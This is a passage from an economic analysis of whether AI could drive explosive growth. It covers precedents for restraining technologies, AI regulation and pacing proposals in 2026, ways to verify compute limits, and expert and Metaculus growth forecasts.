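**Genetically modified crops.** Farmers began planting genetically modified crops on a large scale in 1996. The European Union approved no new ones between 1998 and 2004, and its farmers have since grown almost no modified crops except one type of insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. By 2019, farmers worldwide were growing modified crops on about 190 million hectares, more than a tenth of all cropland.

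In a 2014 review of earlier studies, the economists Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim found that genetically modified crops had raised yields by 22% and farmers' profits by 68% on average. Farming makes up less than 2% of the EU's economy, so even a 22% increase in all farm output would add less than half a per cent to GDP. Europe also kept importing modified soya for animal feed, which reduced the economic loss from restricting the crops.

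**Human germline editing** changes an embryo's genes in a way that its descendants will inherit. A European convention banned it in 1997, and a 2020 survey by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found 75 countries that prohibited it and none that expressly allowed it. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Outsiders learned of the breach from journalists and from He's own announcement, not from inspections. Countries have so far given up little economically by banning it, because parents can avoid many inherited diseases by screening embryos, and any gain in a child's productivity would take about 20 years to appear.

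**Supersonic flight over land.** The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the country in 1973. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) explains that researchers could not identify an acceptable level of sonic boom at the time. The agency tried in 1986 and 1990 to develop takeoff and landing noise rules for future supersonic aircraft, but withdrew its proposal in 1994. It did not propose repealing the ban until June 2026, after a presidential order. The 2026 proposal would allow aircraft to fly at any speed as long as the boom's pressure at ground level stayed at or below 0.11 pounds per square foot.

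The ban on supersonic flight over land has outlasted half a century of progress in aircraft design. Lifting it earlier would probably have brought only a small gain. The supersonic airliner Concorde could legally fly over the Atlantic from 1976 to 2003, but only 14 entered airline service.

| Technology | How widely countries held back | How long | Output forgone | How easily outsiders could see a breach |
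|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Some countries, while others expanded | Decades | Perhaps 1% of GDP where countries held back | Very easily |
| Modified crops | Mainly Europe and parts of Africa and Asia | Nearly 30 years | Under 0.5% of GDP in Europe | By testing plants |
| Germline editing | Almost worldwide | Nearly 30 years | Very small so far | With difficulty |
| Supersonic flight over land | The United States and many others | More than 50 years | Small | Very easily, by ear or radar |
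| English machinery exports | One country | About 60 years | Large for the countries it tried to exclude | With difficulty |

These cases mostly support Erdil and Besiroglu. Restraint lasted when it cost around 1% of GDP or less, and only germline editing, the least profitable of the technologies, came close to a worldwide ban. The English ban covered machines that did transform economies, and it failed. But no government has had to decide whether to give up a tenfold rise in output, and an unusually valuable technology could also be unusually frightening. The cases also suggest that a restriction can remain long after its original reason is gone if nobody gains enough from removing it.

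### Rules and proposals in late 2026

Current AI laws aim to improve safety, not to limit growth. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations belongs in this group. California's 2025 law requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The EU act also bans a few uses, such as social scoring, but neither law limits how many workers firms may replace.

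Proposals now go further than these laws. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or pause the development of the most advanced AI, but warned that a slowdown by only some developers could make things less safe (The Irish Times, 2026). In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), it asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if necessary. The statement does not demand a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out.

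In September the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). The sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois AI safety laws had already proposed an independently verified agreement to pace development until safety research caught up (*Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office).

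ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes how Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, ranked possible international agreements by difficulty. A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Agreeing to test models before release would be harder, and agreeing on a speed limit for AI systems that develop their own successors would be harder still. Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage. Even this speed limit would mainly delay full automation, and would not restrict what firms could do with machines afterwards.

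Governments have agreed to much less. President Donald Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and said the next day that they would set up "joint guardrails" for AI. China's official account gives little more detail, according to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*. That post also describes an article published a few days earlier in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, which warned that AI could threaten human survival but did not call for a slowdown. The US Treasury secretary said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this would work.

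No treaty yet limits how fast countries may develop or adopt AI. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei worries that political institutions move far more slowly than the technology. That slowness could raise growth if governments fail to restrain AI in time, or lower it if they fail to remove old rules that restrain AI by accident.

A treaty limiting growth would also have to be acceptable to countries that are behind. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to use threats to encourage a mutual one. Poorer countries would have the same objection to a cap on growth. If income per person grew by 5% a year in a country with a tenth of American income, and by 2% in the United States, catching up would take about 80 years. A cap that poorer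 countries could accept would have to let them grow faster than rich ones, which would give some of them time to become rivals.

### What inspectors could see

Countries don't have to trust each other to make an agreement work. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint makes sense for each side if it is confident enough that the other is also constrained. Advanced AI chips are the most promising thing to check. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require. Governments could register chips as they leave the factory, inspect the data centres that house them, and check what the operators are doing. Satellites could spot a data centre that uses as much power as a city.

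Inspectors could probably enforce a fixed limit on the size of training runs for several years, but not for 30. Erdil and Besiroglu cite two estimates for image-recognition AI, in which the computing needed for a given result halves every 16 months or every nine months. Even the slower rate, if it somehow continued for 30 years, would reduce a run of 10^27 calculations to about 2 × 10^20, which one of today's data-centre chips could finish in about a week. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit and monitoring more people. The human brain learns with very little energy, which suggests that training could eventually need so few resources that governments couldn't police it without extreme surveillance.

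A limit on the total number of chips might restrain growth more than a limit on training, because AI workers need chips to run on. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the computing hardware in the world could run at most about 100 million simulated workers, compared with a human labour force of about 3.6 billion. Freezing the number of chips at that level would have left machines unable to replace most people, however capable they were. But a 36-fold gain in efficiency would offset the freeze, and that would take about four years if efficiency doubled every nine months.

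Fast growth would be hard to hide. An economy that grew by 30% a year would need new power stations, mines and factories, which foreign governments could see from space. A cap on growth might therefore be easier to verify than a cap on AI training. Enforcing the cap would be harder than verifying it, because a country that had broken it for several years would have become much stronger.

### The wish for safety and the fear of rivals

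People might want slower growth even without pressure from a rival. In the interview with Epoch AI, Trammell explained that as people get richer, extra consumption is worth less to them and they have more to lose by dying, so they should be willing to give up more consumption for safety. Rich societies do spend a larger share of their income on medicine than poor ones.

The effect could be large. θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If θ is 2, the amount a rich person would pay to avoid a small risk of death rises roughly with the square of consumption. Someone who became ten times richer would pay about a hundred times as much, or ten times as large a share of their income. But people would need about nine years of 30% growth to become that much richer, so this wish for safety might end a period of explosive growth but not stop it from starting.

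Trammell also doubts that the trend must continue. Health care's share of GDP has recently fallen slightly in the United States and some other rich countries. New goods could also make people less cautious. If machines were about to invent pills that stopped ageing, or devices that brought overwhelming joy, many people might accept a higher risk of disaster to get them sooner.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) gives another reason for caution, which applies before people become rich. In its model, society learns over time how dangerous a new technology is, so it should adopt the technology gradually. If the possible damage is large and rises with the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. Companies that don't pay for all the damage they cause may adopt it too quickly. In the model, the best path usually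 starts with slow adoption and then speeds up, so a government that followed it would delay fast growth but might later allow it.

Military rivalry makes countries less likely to limit growth. Trammell expects them to keep racing each other even if all of them would prefer more safety. He thinks this roughly offsets the chance that people decide to limit growth, but his example of a limit was 30% a year, which would still be explosive growth.

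Amodei compares limits on AI to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while leaving each side able to deter the other. The comparison supports the idea that enemies can agree on limits, but the missile caps also saved both sides money, because missiles cost money and produce no income. A cap on growth would leave both sides poorer than they could be, so their citizens would have a reason to oppose it every year.

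### What 30 years of growth below 5% would take

Regulation alone could keep world growth below 5% for 30 years after full automation only if restrictions were in place almost from the start and covered nearly all of the world economy. If the covered countries grew by 3% a year, a country outside the restrictions that began with 1% of world output could grow by up to about 14% a year for the whole period without pushing world growth above 5%. A cartel that controlled chips and advanced machinery might be able to keep such a country from growing faster than that.

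The restrictions would also have to apply to physical production, not only to AI training. This could mean reserving a large part of essential work for people, refusing permits for new power stations, or tightly limiting the number of chips. These rules would have to stay in force through at least seven American presidential elections and every change of leadership in China and other large countries.

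How hard that would be depends on how fast growth would otherwise be:

| Growth without restrictions | Size of the economy after 30 years, relative to growth of 5% |
|---|---|
| 8% | 2.3 times |
| 10% | 4 times |
| 20% | 55 times |
| 30% | About 600 times |

If scarce robots or consumers' tastes already limited growth to 8% a year, ordinary licences and permits might bring it below 5% without a treaty. If machines could make the economy grow by 30% a year, governments would have to give up almost all of the possible gain to keep growth below 5%. That seems unlikely unless a disaster convinced the leading countries that faster growth was too dangerous, or one power became strong enough to restrain itself and everyone else.

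Even then, the restrictions might only delay the peak in growth. If research and better machine designs kept accumulating while the law stopped firms from using them, growth after repeal could be faster than if governments had never intervened.

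## What forecasters and economists expect

No model covers machine costs, automated research, consumers' tastes, slow adoption and regulation together, so forecasters have to weigh them by judgement. Most economists who have made forecasts expect US growth of less than 5% a year even with very capable AI, while some people in the AI industry expect 10%, 30% or more. Few of these forecasts are about growth after full automation.

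### A survey of economists and AI experts

The most detailed survey is from the Forecasting Research Institute, which collected answers from October 2025 to February 2026 and published the results in March 2026. The respondents were 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Superforecasters are people who made unusually accurate predictions in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly about geopolitics.

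Everyone first gave an unconditional forecast of US growth, which reflects their own view of how fast AI will improve. The median forecast in every group was about 2.5% a year for 2025–29, slightly higher than most official and commercial forecasts of around 2%.

Respondents then forecast growth under three scenarios for what AI can do by 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It can do the work of any freelance programmer or paralegal and finish years of research in months or days. Robots can help in any home or factory. A task counts only if AI can do it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average.

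The table gives median forecasts of yearly growth, averaged over five years. It combines the two groups of AI experts, as the institute does.

| Group | 2025–29, unconditional | 2025–29, rapid scenario | 2045–49, unconditional | 2045–49, rapid scenario | 10th to 90th percentile for 2045–49, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
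| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

Even the highest median is far below explosive growth. US growth last exceeded the economists' 3.5% forecast over a ten-year period in 1992–2001, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The forecasts are for the late 2040s, 15 to 20 years after the machines in this scenario arrive, which leaves time for adoption.

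The economists' other answers suggest that they did not picture an economy in which machines do everything, so this is not strong evidence for low growth after full automation. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expects the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 55% in 2050, a drop of about an eighth. Some economists also argued that growth would suffer if many people stopped working, but this would matter much less if machines could do all their work.

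The surveyed economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was slow adoption, and they often cited electricity and personal computers as precedents. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Most of these factors would delay automation or partly offset its effects. The survey is therefore better evidence that economists expect a long period of incomplete automation than it is of how fast the economy would grow after full automation.

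### What the economists disagree about

In 2025, Cunningham compared published forecasts and concluded that people disagreed mainly about how fast AI would improve, and much less about economics. The Forecasting Research Institute reached the opposite conclusion from its own data. It combined the economists' forecasts into one distribution and divided the variance, a measure of spread, by source.

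About 84% of the variance in economists' growth forecasts for 2025–29 came from each economist's own uncertainty. Disagreement between economists accounted for the other 16%, almost all of it about how fast the economy would grow in a given AI scenario. Only 0.3% of the total variance came from disagreement about how likely the rapid scenario was. The results for 2045–49 were similar.

This finding arises partly because these economists expect rapid progress to change growth only a little. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, the gap between those probabilities changes expected growth by only 0.13 points. If rapid progress meant growth of 30%, the same gap would change expected growth by almost 4 points. Cunningham could therefore still be right about the disagreement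 between economists and people who build AI.

The scenarios also combine mental and physical abilities, so some of the apparent disagreement about economics may come from different assumptions about robots. One economist forecasting for the rapid scenario might imagine robots that can build a house, while another imagines robots that struggle with stairs. The institute thinks these differences had a limited effect, but it reports that respondents who departed from the scenario usually assumed slower progress in robotics.

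### Forecasts for the years after AGI

Questions on Metaculus come closer to the subject because they are about what happens after AGI arrives. In June 2025, the median forecast for world economic growth five years after AGI was 9.4% a year, with quartiles of 3.9% and 23.3%. The 32 forecasters also gave a 2.5% chance of growth above 100% a year and a 3.1% chance that the world economy would shrink by more than 5% a year.

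By November 2025 the Metaculus median had fallen to 7.6%, with 33 forecasters. In a group this small, a few people changing their minds can move the median by a couple of percentage points.

Another question is how long after AGI it will take for world output to first be 25% higher than in every previous year. In July 2026 the combined forecast of 69 people on Metaculus was 3.35 years. This could be consistent with a median of 8% or 9% if growth peaks only briefly. One year of 25% growth and four of 3% would average 7.1%, and two years of 25% and three of 3% would average 11.3%.

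The most relevant forecast comes from Barnett's question about peak growth. In October 2024, 165 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 57% chance that world growth would reach 30% in at least one of the 15 years after human-level AI. At about the same time, forecasters on the site gave only a 34% chance that world output would double within four years at some point before 2050, which requires about 19% growth a year. They expected the first year of 30% growth to come around 2051. People can therefore think that human-level AI would probably lead to explosive growth and still expect that growth to be decades away.

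### Individual judgements

In their 2023 debate, Clancy and Besiroglu defined explosive growth as at least ten times the yearly growth rate of the past century, lasting for at least a decade. Clancy took this threshold to be about 20% a year. At that rate, an economy would grow as much in ten years as it ordinarily would in 90. Assuming AI that automates the vast majority of today's tasks, Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65%. Clancy put it at 10–20%, with most of that probability on growth near the bottom of the explosive range.

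Clancy and Besiroglu agreed on much of the theory but drew different lessons from the past. Clancy pointed out that although firms could in principle have built as many machines as they wanted for dock work, assembly and calculation, automating those tasks had not sped up growth. Besiroglu replied that each of those machines did a small part of production and needed expensive changes elsewhere. He argued that one AI system could take over many tasks together, and that developers could improve it just by using more chips.

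Besiroglu was a little more cautious in a later paper with Erdil. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, they gave roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human workers. In the 2025 interview with Epoch AI, Trammell thought explosive growth was more likely than not over the next 50 years. Two Epoch AI researchers put the chance at about 10% by the mid-2030s. These estimates are compatible because most of the probability could fall after the mid-2030s.

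Benjamin Jones, an economist who reviewed Davidson's 2021 report, objected that explosive growth would require a much larger acceleration than the one in the nineteenth century. He agrees that growth accelerated greatly then. If income per person had always grown by 2% a year, people in 1670 would have had about one-fiftieth of what people had in 1870, too little to survive on. Growth must therefore have been close to zero for most of history. But the rise from almost zero to today's rate was only about three percentage points, and explosive growth would add about 27 more.

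Davidson measures the same history in ratios, so a rise in growth from 3% to 30% is another tenfold increase like earlier ones. Ratios make sense if growth speeds up because more output leads to more workers and ideas, which raise output further. If the main obstacle is how much an economy can build or reorganise in a year, percentage points make more sense, because a past rise of three points shows little about whether a rise of 27 is possible. The historical record fits both views, so Jones's objection is a reason to be cautious about explosive growth but not to rule it out.

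### The next ten to fifteen years

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) call growth above 10% in advanced economies "extremely unlikely" within 10 to 15 years and consider 4–5% a more reasonable baseline. They expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively, but doubt that this will make the economy grow that fast. They were responding to people in the AI industry such as Amodei, who has said AI could push growth to 10–15% a year, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote that growth could reach 30% or more in the coming decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to plan for the economy to double, perhaps more than once, in the 2030s.

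Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth would require five things at once. Automation would have to be fast and cover the whole economy. People would have to keep spending heavily on the goods machines make. Firms would need enough customers to justify investing. AI-driven cyberattacks would have to leave most of the gain intact, and automated research would have to make technology improve explosively.

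If the five conditions were independent and each had a 70% chance of holding, the chance that all five would hold would be only 17%. But they are not independent, because fast automation of the whole economy would also make automated research more likely. The last condition may not be necessary, since cheap machines and high saving could push growth above 10% without better technology. The case against double-digit growth by 2040 therefore depends mostly on slow automation and on what people buy. Moll and Imas make no claim about 2080 or 2100, when the economy may be much closer to full automation.

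They also suspect that people give high growth forecasts because they don't consider how the rates compound. Someone who expects to be twice as rich in 15 years is forecasting growth of 4.7% a year. Converting between rates and totals is a useful check, but failing to do it doesn't explain every difference between forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for growth rates and still got medians of 3.5% to 5.3% for the rapid scenario in the late 2040s.

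### Bets on fast growth

Moll has also bet on this view. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms, which he and Andrew Ho agreed in August with the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. MacAskill's side wins if US output per person in any quarter through 2033 is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. The population figure must include only humans, in case official statistics ever count AI systems.

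MacAskill's side staked $60,000 against $240,000. At those odds, both sides would break even on average if the chance of such growth were 20%, so MacAskill's side presumably thinks the chance is higher and Moll's side thinks it is lower, but the bet does not show by how much. People who expect to be much richer if they win may demand better odds than their beliefs alone would justify, because the winnings would be worth less to them.

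In an older bet, described in *Explosive Growth Bet*, Matthew Barnett wagered with Ted Sanders that world output or world energy use will exceed 130% of its previous yearly peak before 2043. Barnett could win on energy use even if a physical expansion didn't show up in GDP statistics because consumers had shifted their spending elsewhere.

### Why more argument has not brought agreement

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament meant to help experts with opposing views persuade one another. According to Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. They read one another's reasons and could earn rewards for predicting what the other group would say. The superforecasters' median estimate fell from 5% to 2.5%,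 while the AI experts' was 25% at both the start and the end.

The institute then brought together 22 people with opposing views about AI. Over two months, they each spent 20 to 80 hours learning to summarise the other side's arguments to its satisfaction, but their forecasts still didn't converge.

Clancy, who wrote the essay and still considers himself a sceptic, thinks the arguments on both sides are weak. Models give ordinary or explosive growth depending on their assumptions, so people rely on beliefs they formed long before they thought about AI. An economist who has studied a century of steady growth has different expectations from an engineer who has watched computing improve exponentially.

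If Clancy is right, personal probabilities add little evidence beyond the models and history they are based on. They still show how thoughtful people weigh that evidence, but similar forecasts from people with the same training aren't fully independent.

### Different questions behind the numbers

Forecasts of how much AI will add to yearly growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Part of a range this wide comes from comparing forecasts of different things.

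| Forecast | Date | Condition | Place and period | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists, Forecasting Research Institute | 2025–26 | AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030 | US, average for 2045–49 | Median of 3.5% |
| Metaculus | November 2025 | AGI arrives | World, five years after AGI | Median of 7.6% |
| Metaculus | October 2024 | Human-level AI arrives | World, any of the next 15 years | 57% chance of 30% growth |
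| Besiroglu, in Clancy and Besiroglu | 2023 | AI automates the vast majority of tasks | World, for at least ten years | 65% chance of tenfold growth rates |
| Clancy, in Clancy and Besiroglu | 2023 | The same | The same | 10–20% chance |
| AI experts, in Asterisk | 2022 | None | World, any year before 2100 | 25% chance of more than 15% growth |
| Superforecasters, in Asterisk | 2022 | None | The same | 2.5% chance at the end |
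| Moll and Imas | September 2026 | None | Advanced economies, next 10–15 years | More than 10% "extremely unlikely" |
| *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* | August 2026 | None | US output per person, any year to 2033 | Break-even chance of 20% for 15% growth |

In 2023 Besiroglu gave an 80% chance that AI able to match people in general would arrive this century. Multiplying that by the 65% chance of explosive growth if such AI exists gives a 52% chance that both happen, so the forecast drops to little more than even when the question doesn't assume that the AI exists.

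Growth in one country is also much easier to raise than growth in the world. If the United States produced a quarter of world output and everyone else grew by 3% a year, US growth of 15% would raise world growth only to 6%. The US economy would have to grow by 111% in a year to raise world growth to 30% on its own.

Forecasters who otherwise agree can differ about timing. Epoch AI recorded a conversation between two of its researchers whose timelines for some milestones, such as sustained growth above 5%, differed by a factor of two or three. A forecaster who expects full automation in 2030 and one who expects it in 2045 could agree completely about its effects and still take opposite sides of a bet that ends in 2033.

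Some survey questions don't specify how large an increase in growth they mean. For example, the Kent Clark Center asked leading economists whether AI would bring a "substantial increase" in the growth of income per person over ten years. Economists could agree whether they expected AI to add half a percentage point to growth or ten points.

Clancy and Besiroglu used the same definition and condition but still disagreed widely. They differed on how strongly they expected frictions such as scarce human tasks, regulation and slow adoption to hold the economy back.

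### Who answers, and what they see first

The Forecasting Research Institute invited 4,866 experts, and 147 (about 3%) completed the survey. It kept 121 of them after checking that they met its criteria. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited. Adjusting for experience and location hardly changed the results. The institute could not adjust for interest in AI, and people who spend eight hours on a survey about AI are probably more interested in it than most.

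Selection could bias the other groups too. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy is more likely to join an AI company or to make unpaid forecasts on Metaculus about growth after AGI. But the AI experts' median forecast in the survey was only 5.3% in the rapid scenario, so Amodei and Aschenbrenner may be unusual within their own field. The institute acknowledges that its sample may have missed people with the most extreme views.

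The survey's website prominently displayed past growth, which had been between about 2% and 4% for decades, and the institute thinks this may also have pulled forecasts towards that range. Davidson's 30% threshold could instead pull forecasts up, because people who start from that number may not move far enough away from it. When the institute combined the survey forecasts into a single distribution, it treated anything above 10% as 10%, so forecasts of 12% and 60% look the same.

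Medians also hide minority views. If 80 forecasters expected 3% growth and 20 expected 30%, the median would be 3%, the same as if all 100 had expected 3%. Combining the forecasters' full probability distributions would preserve the 20% chance of explosive growth.

Forecasts of AI's abilities have recently changed faster than forecasts of growth. In February 2026 a separate panel run by the institute gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than the survey's respondents had, but made almost the same economic forecasts. Economists who doubt fast growth would presumably want to see signs of it in the economy, not just better AI systems.

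### How a few scenarios make a wide range

A forecaster could be fairly precise about growth in each scenario and still give a very wide overall range. For example, strong frictions might keep peak growth after full automation between 2% and 6%. The slow work of building factories and power stations might hold it between 6% and 20%. Or machines might multiply and improve fast enough to push it to between 20% and 100%.

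The forecaster gives each band a weight and then spreads the probability within it evenly in logarithms, so that going from 20% to 40% takes up as much probability as going from 40% to 80%. If a band runs from a to b, the growth rate a fraction f of the way through its probability is

growth = a × (b/a)^f

With weights of 30%, 45% and 25% on the three bands, the 25th percentile is five-sixths (25/30) of the way through the first band, at 2 × 3^(5/6), or 5%. The median is four-ninths of the way through the second band, at about 10%. The 75th percentile is at the end of the second band, at 20%.

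The weights in this table are illustrative and do not come from any survey.

| Weight on 2–6% | Weight on 6–20% | Weight on 20–100% | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Chance of at least 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 45% | 25% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 19% |
| 45% | 35% | 20% | 4% | 7% | 17% | 15% |
| 15% | 35% | 50% | 8% | 20% | 45% | 37% |

A forecaster who was sure of the middle band would have an interquartile range of about 8% to 15%. In the first row, uncertainty about which band applies widens this to 5% to 20%. Those quartiles are close to Metaculus's in June 2025, but this doesn't support the weights, because many other combinations would fit about as well.

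Better estimates within a band would hardly narrow the overall range. For instance, learning that robots would cost $20,000 instead of $30,000 might shift the growth estimate within the upper band but would not rule out strong frictions. To narrow the range much, a forecaster would need evidence against a whole band, such as proof that consumers would keep buying what machines make, or a reason why governments could never restrict that output.

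The median can also move a lot while the chance of explosive growth changes much less. Between the first row and the second, the median falls from 10% to 7%, while the chance of at least 30% growth falls from 19% to 15%. Someone who expects fairly ordinary growth can therefore still take explosive growth seriously. Writing for Epoch AI in June 2025, Potlogea and Ho argued that high confidence in either direction was probably misplaced, such as putting the chance that growth could exceed 30% a year by the end of the century below 1% or above 99%.
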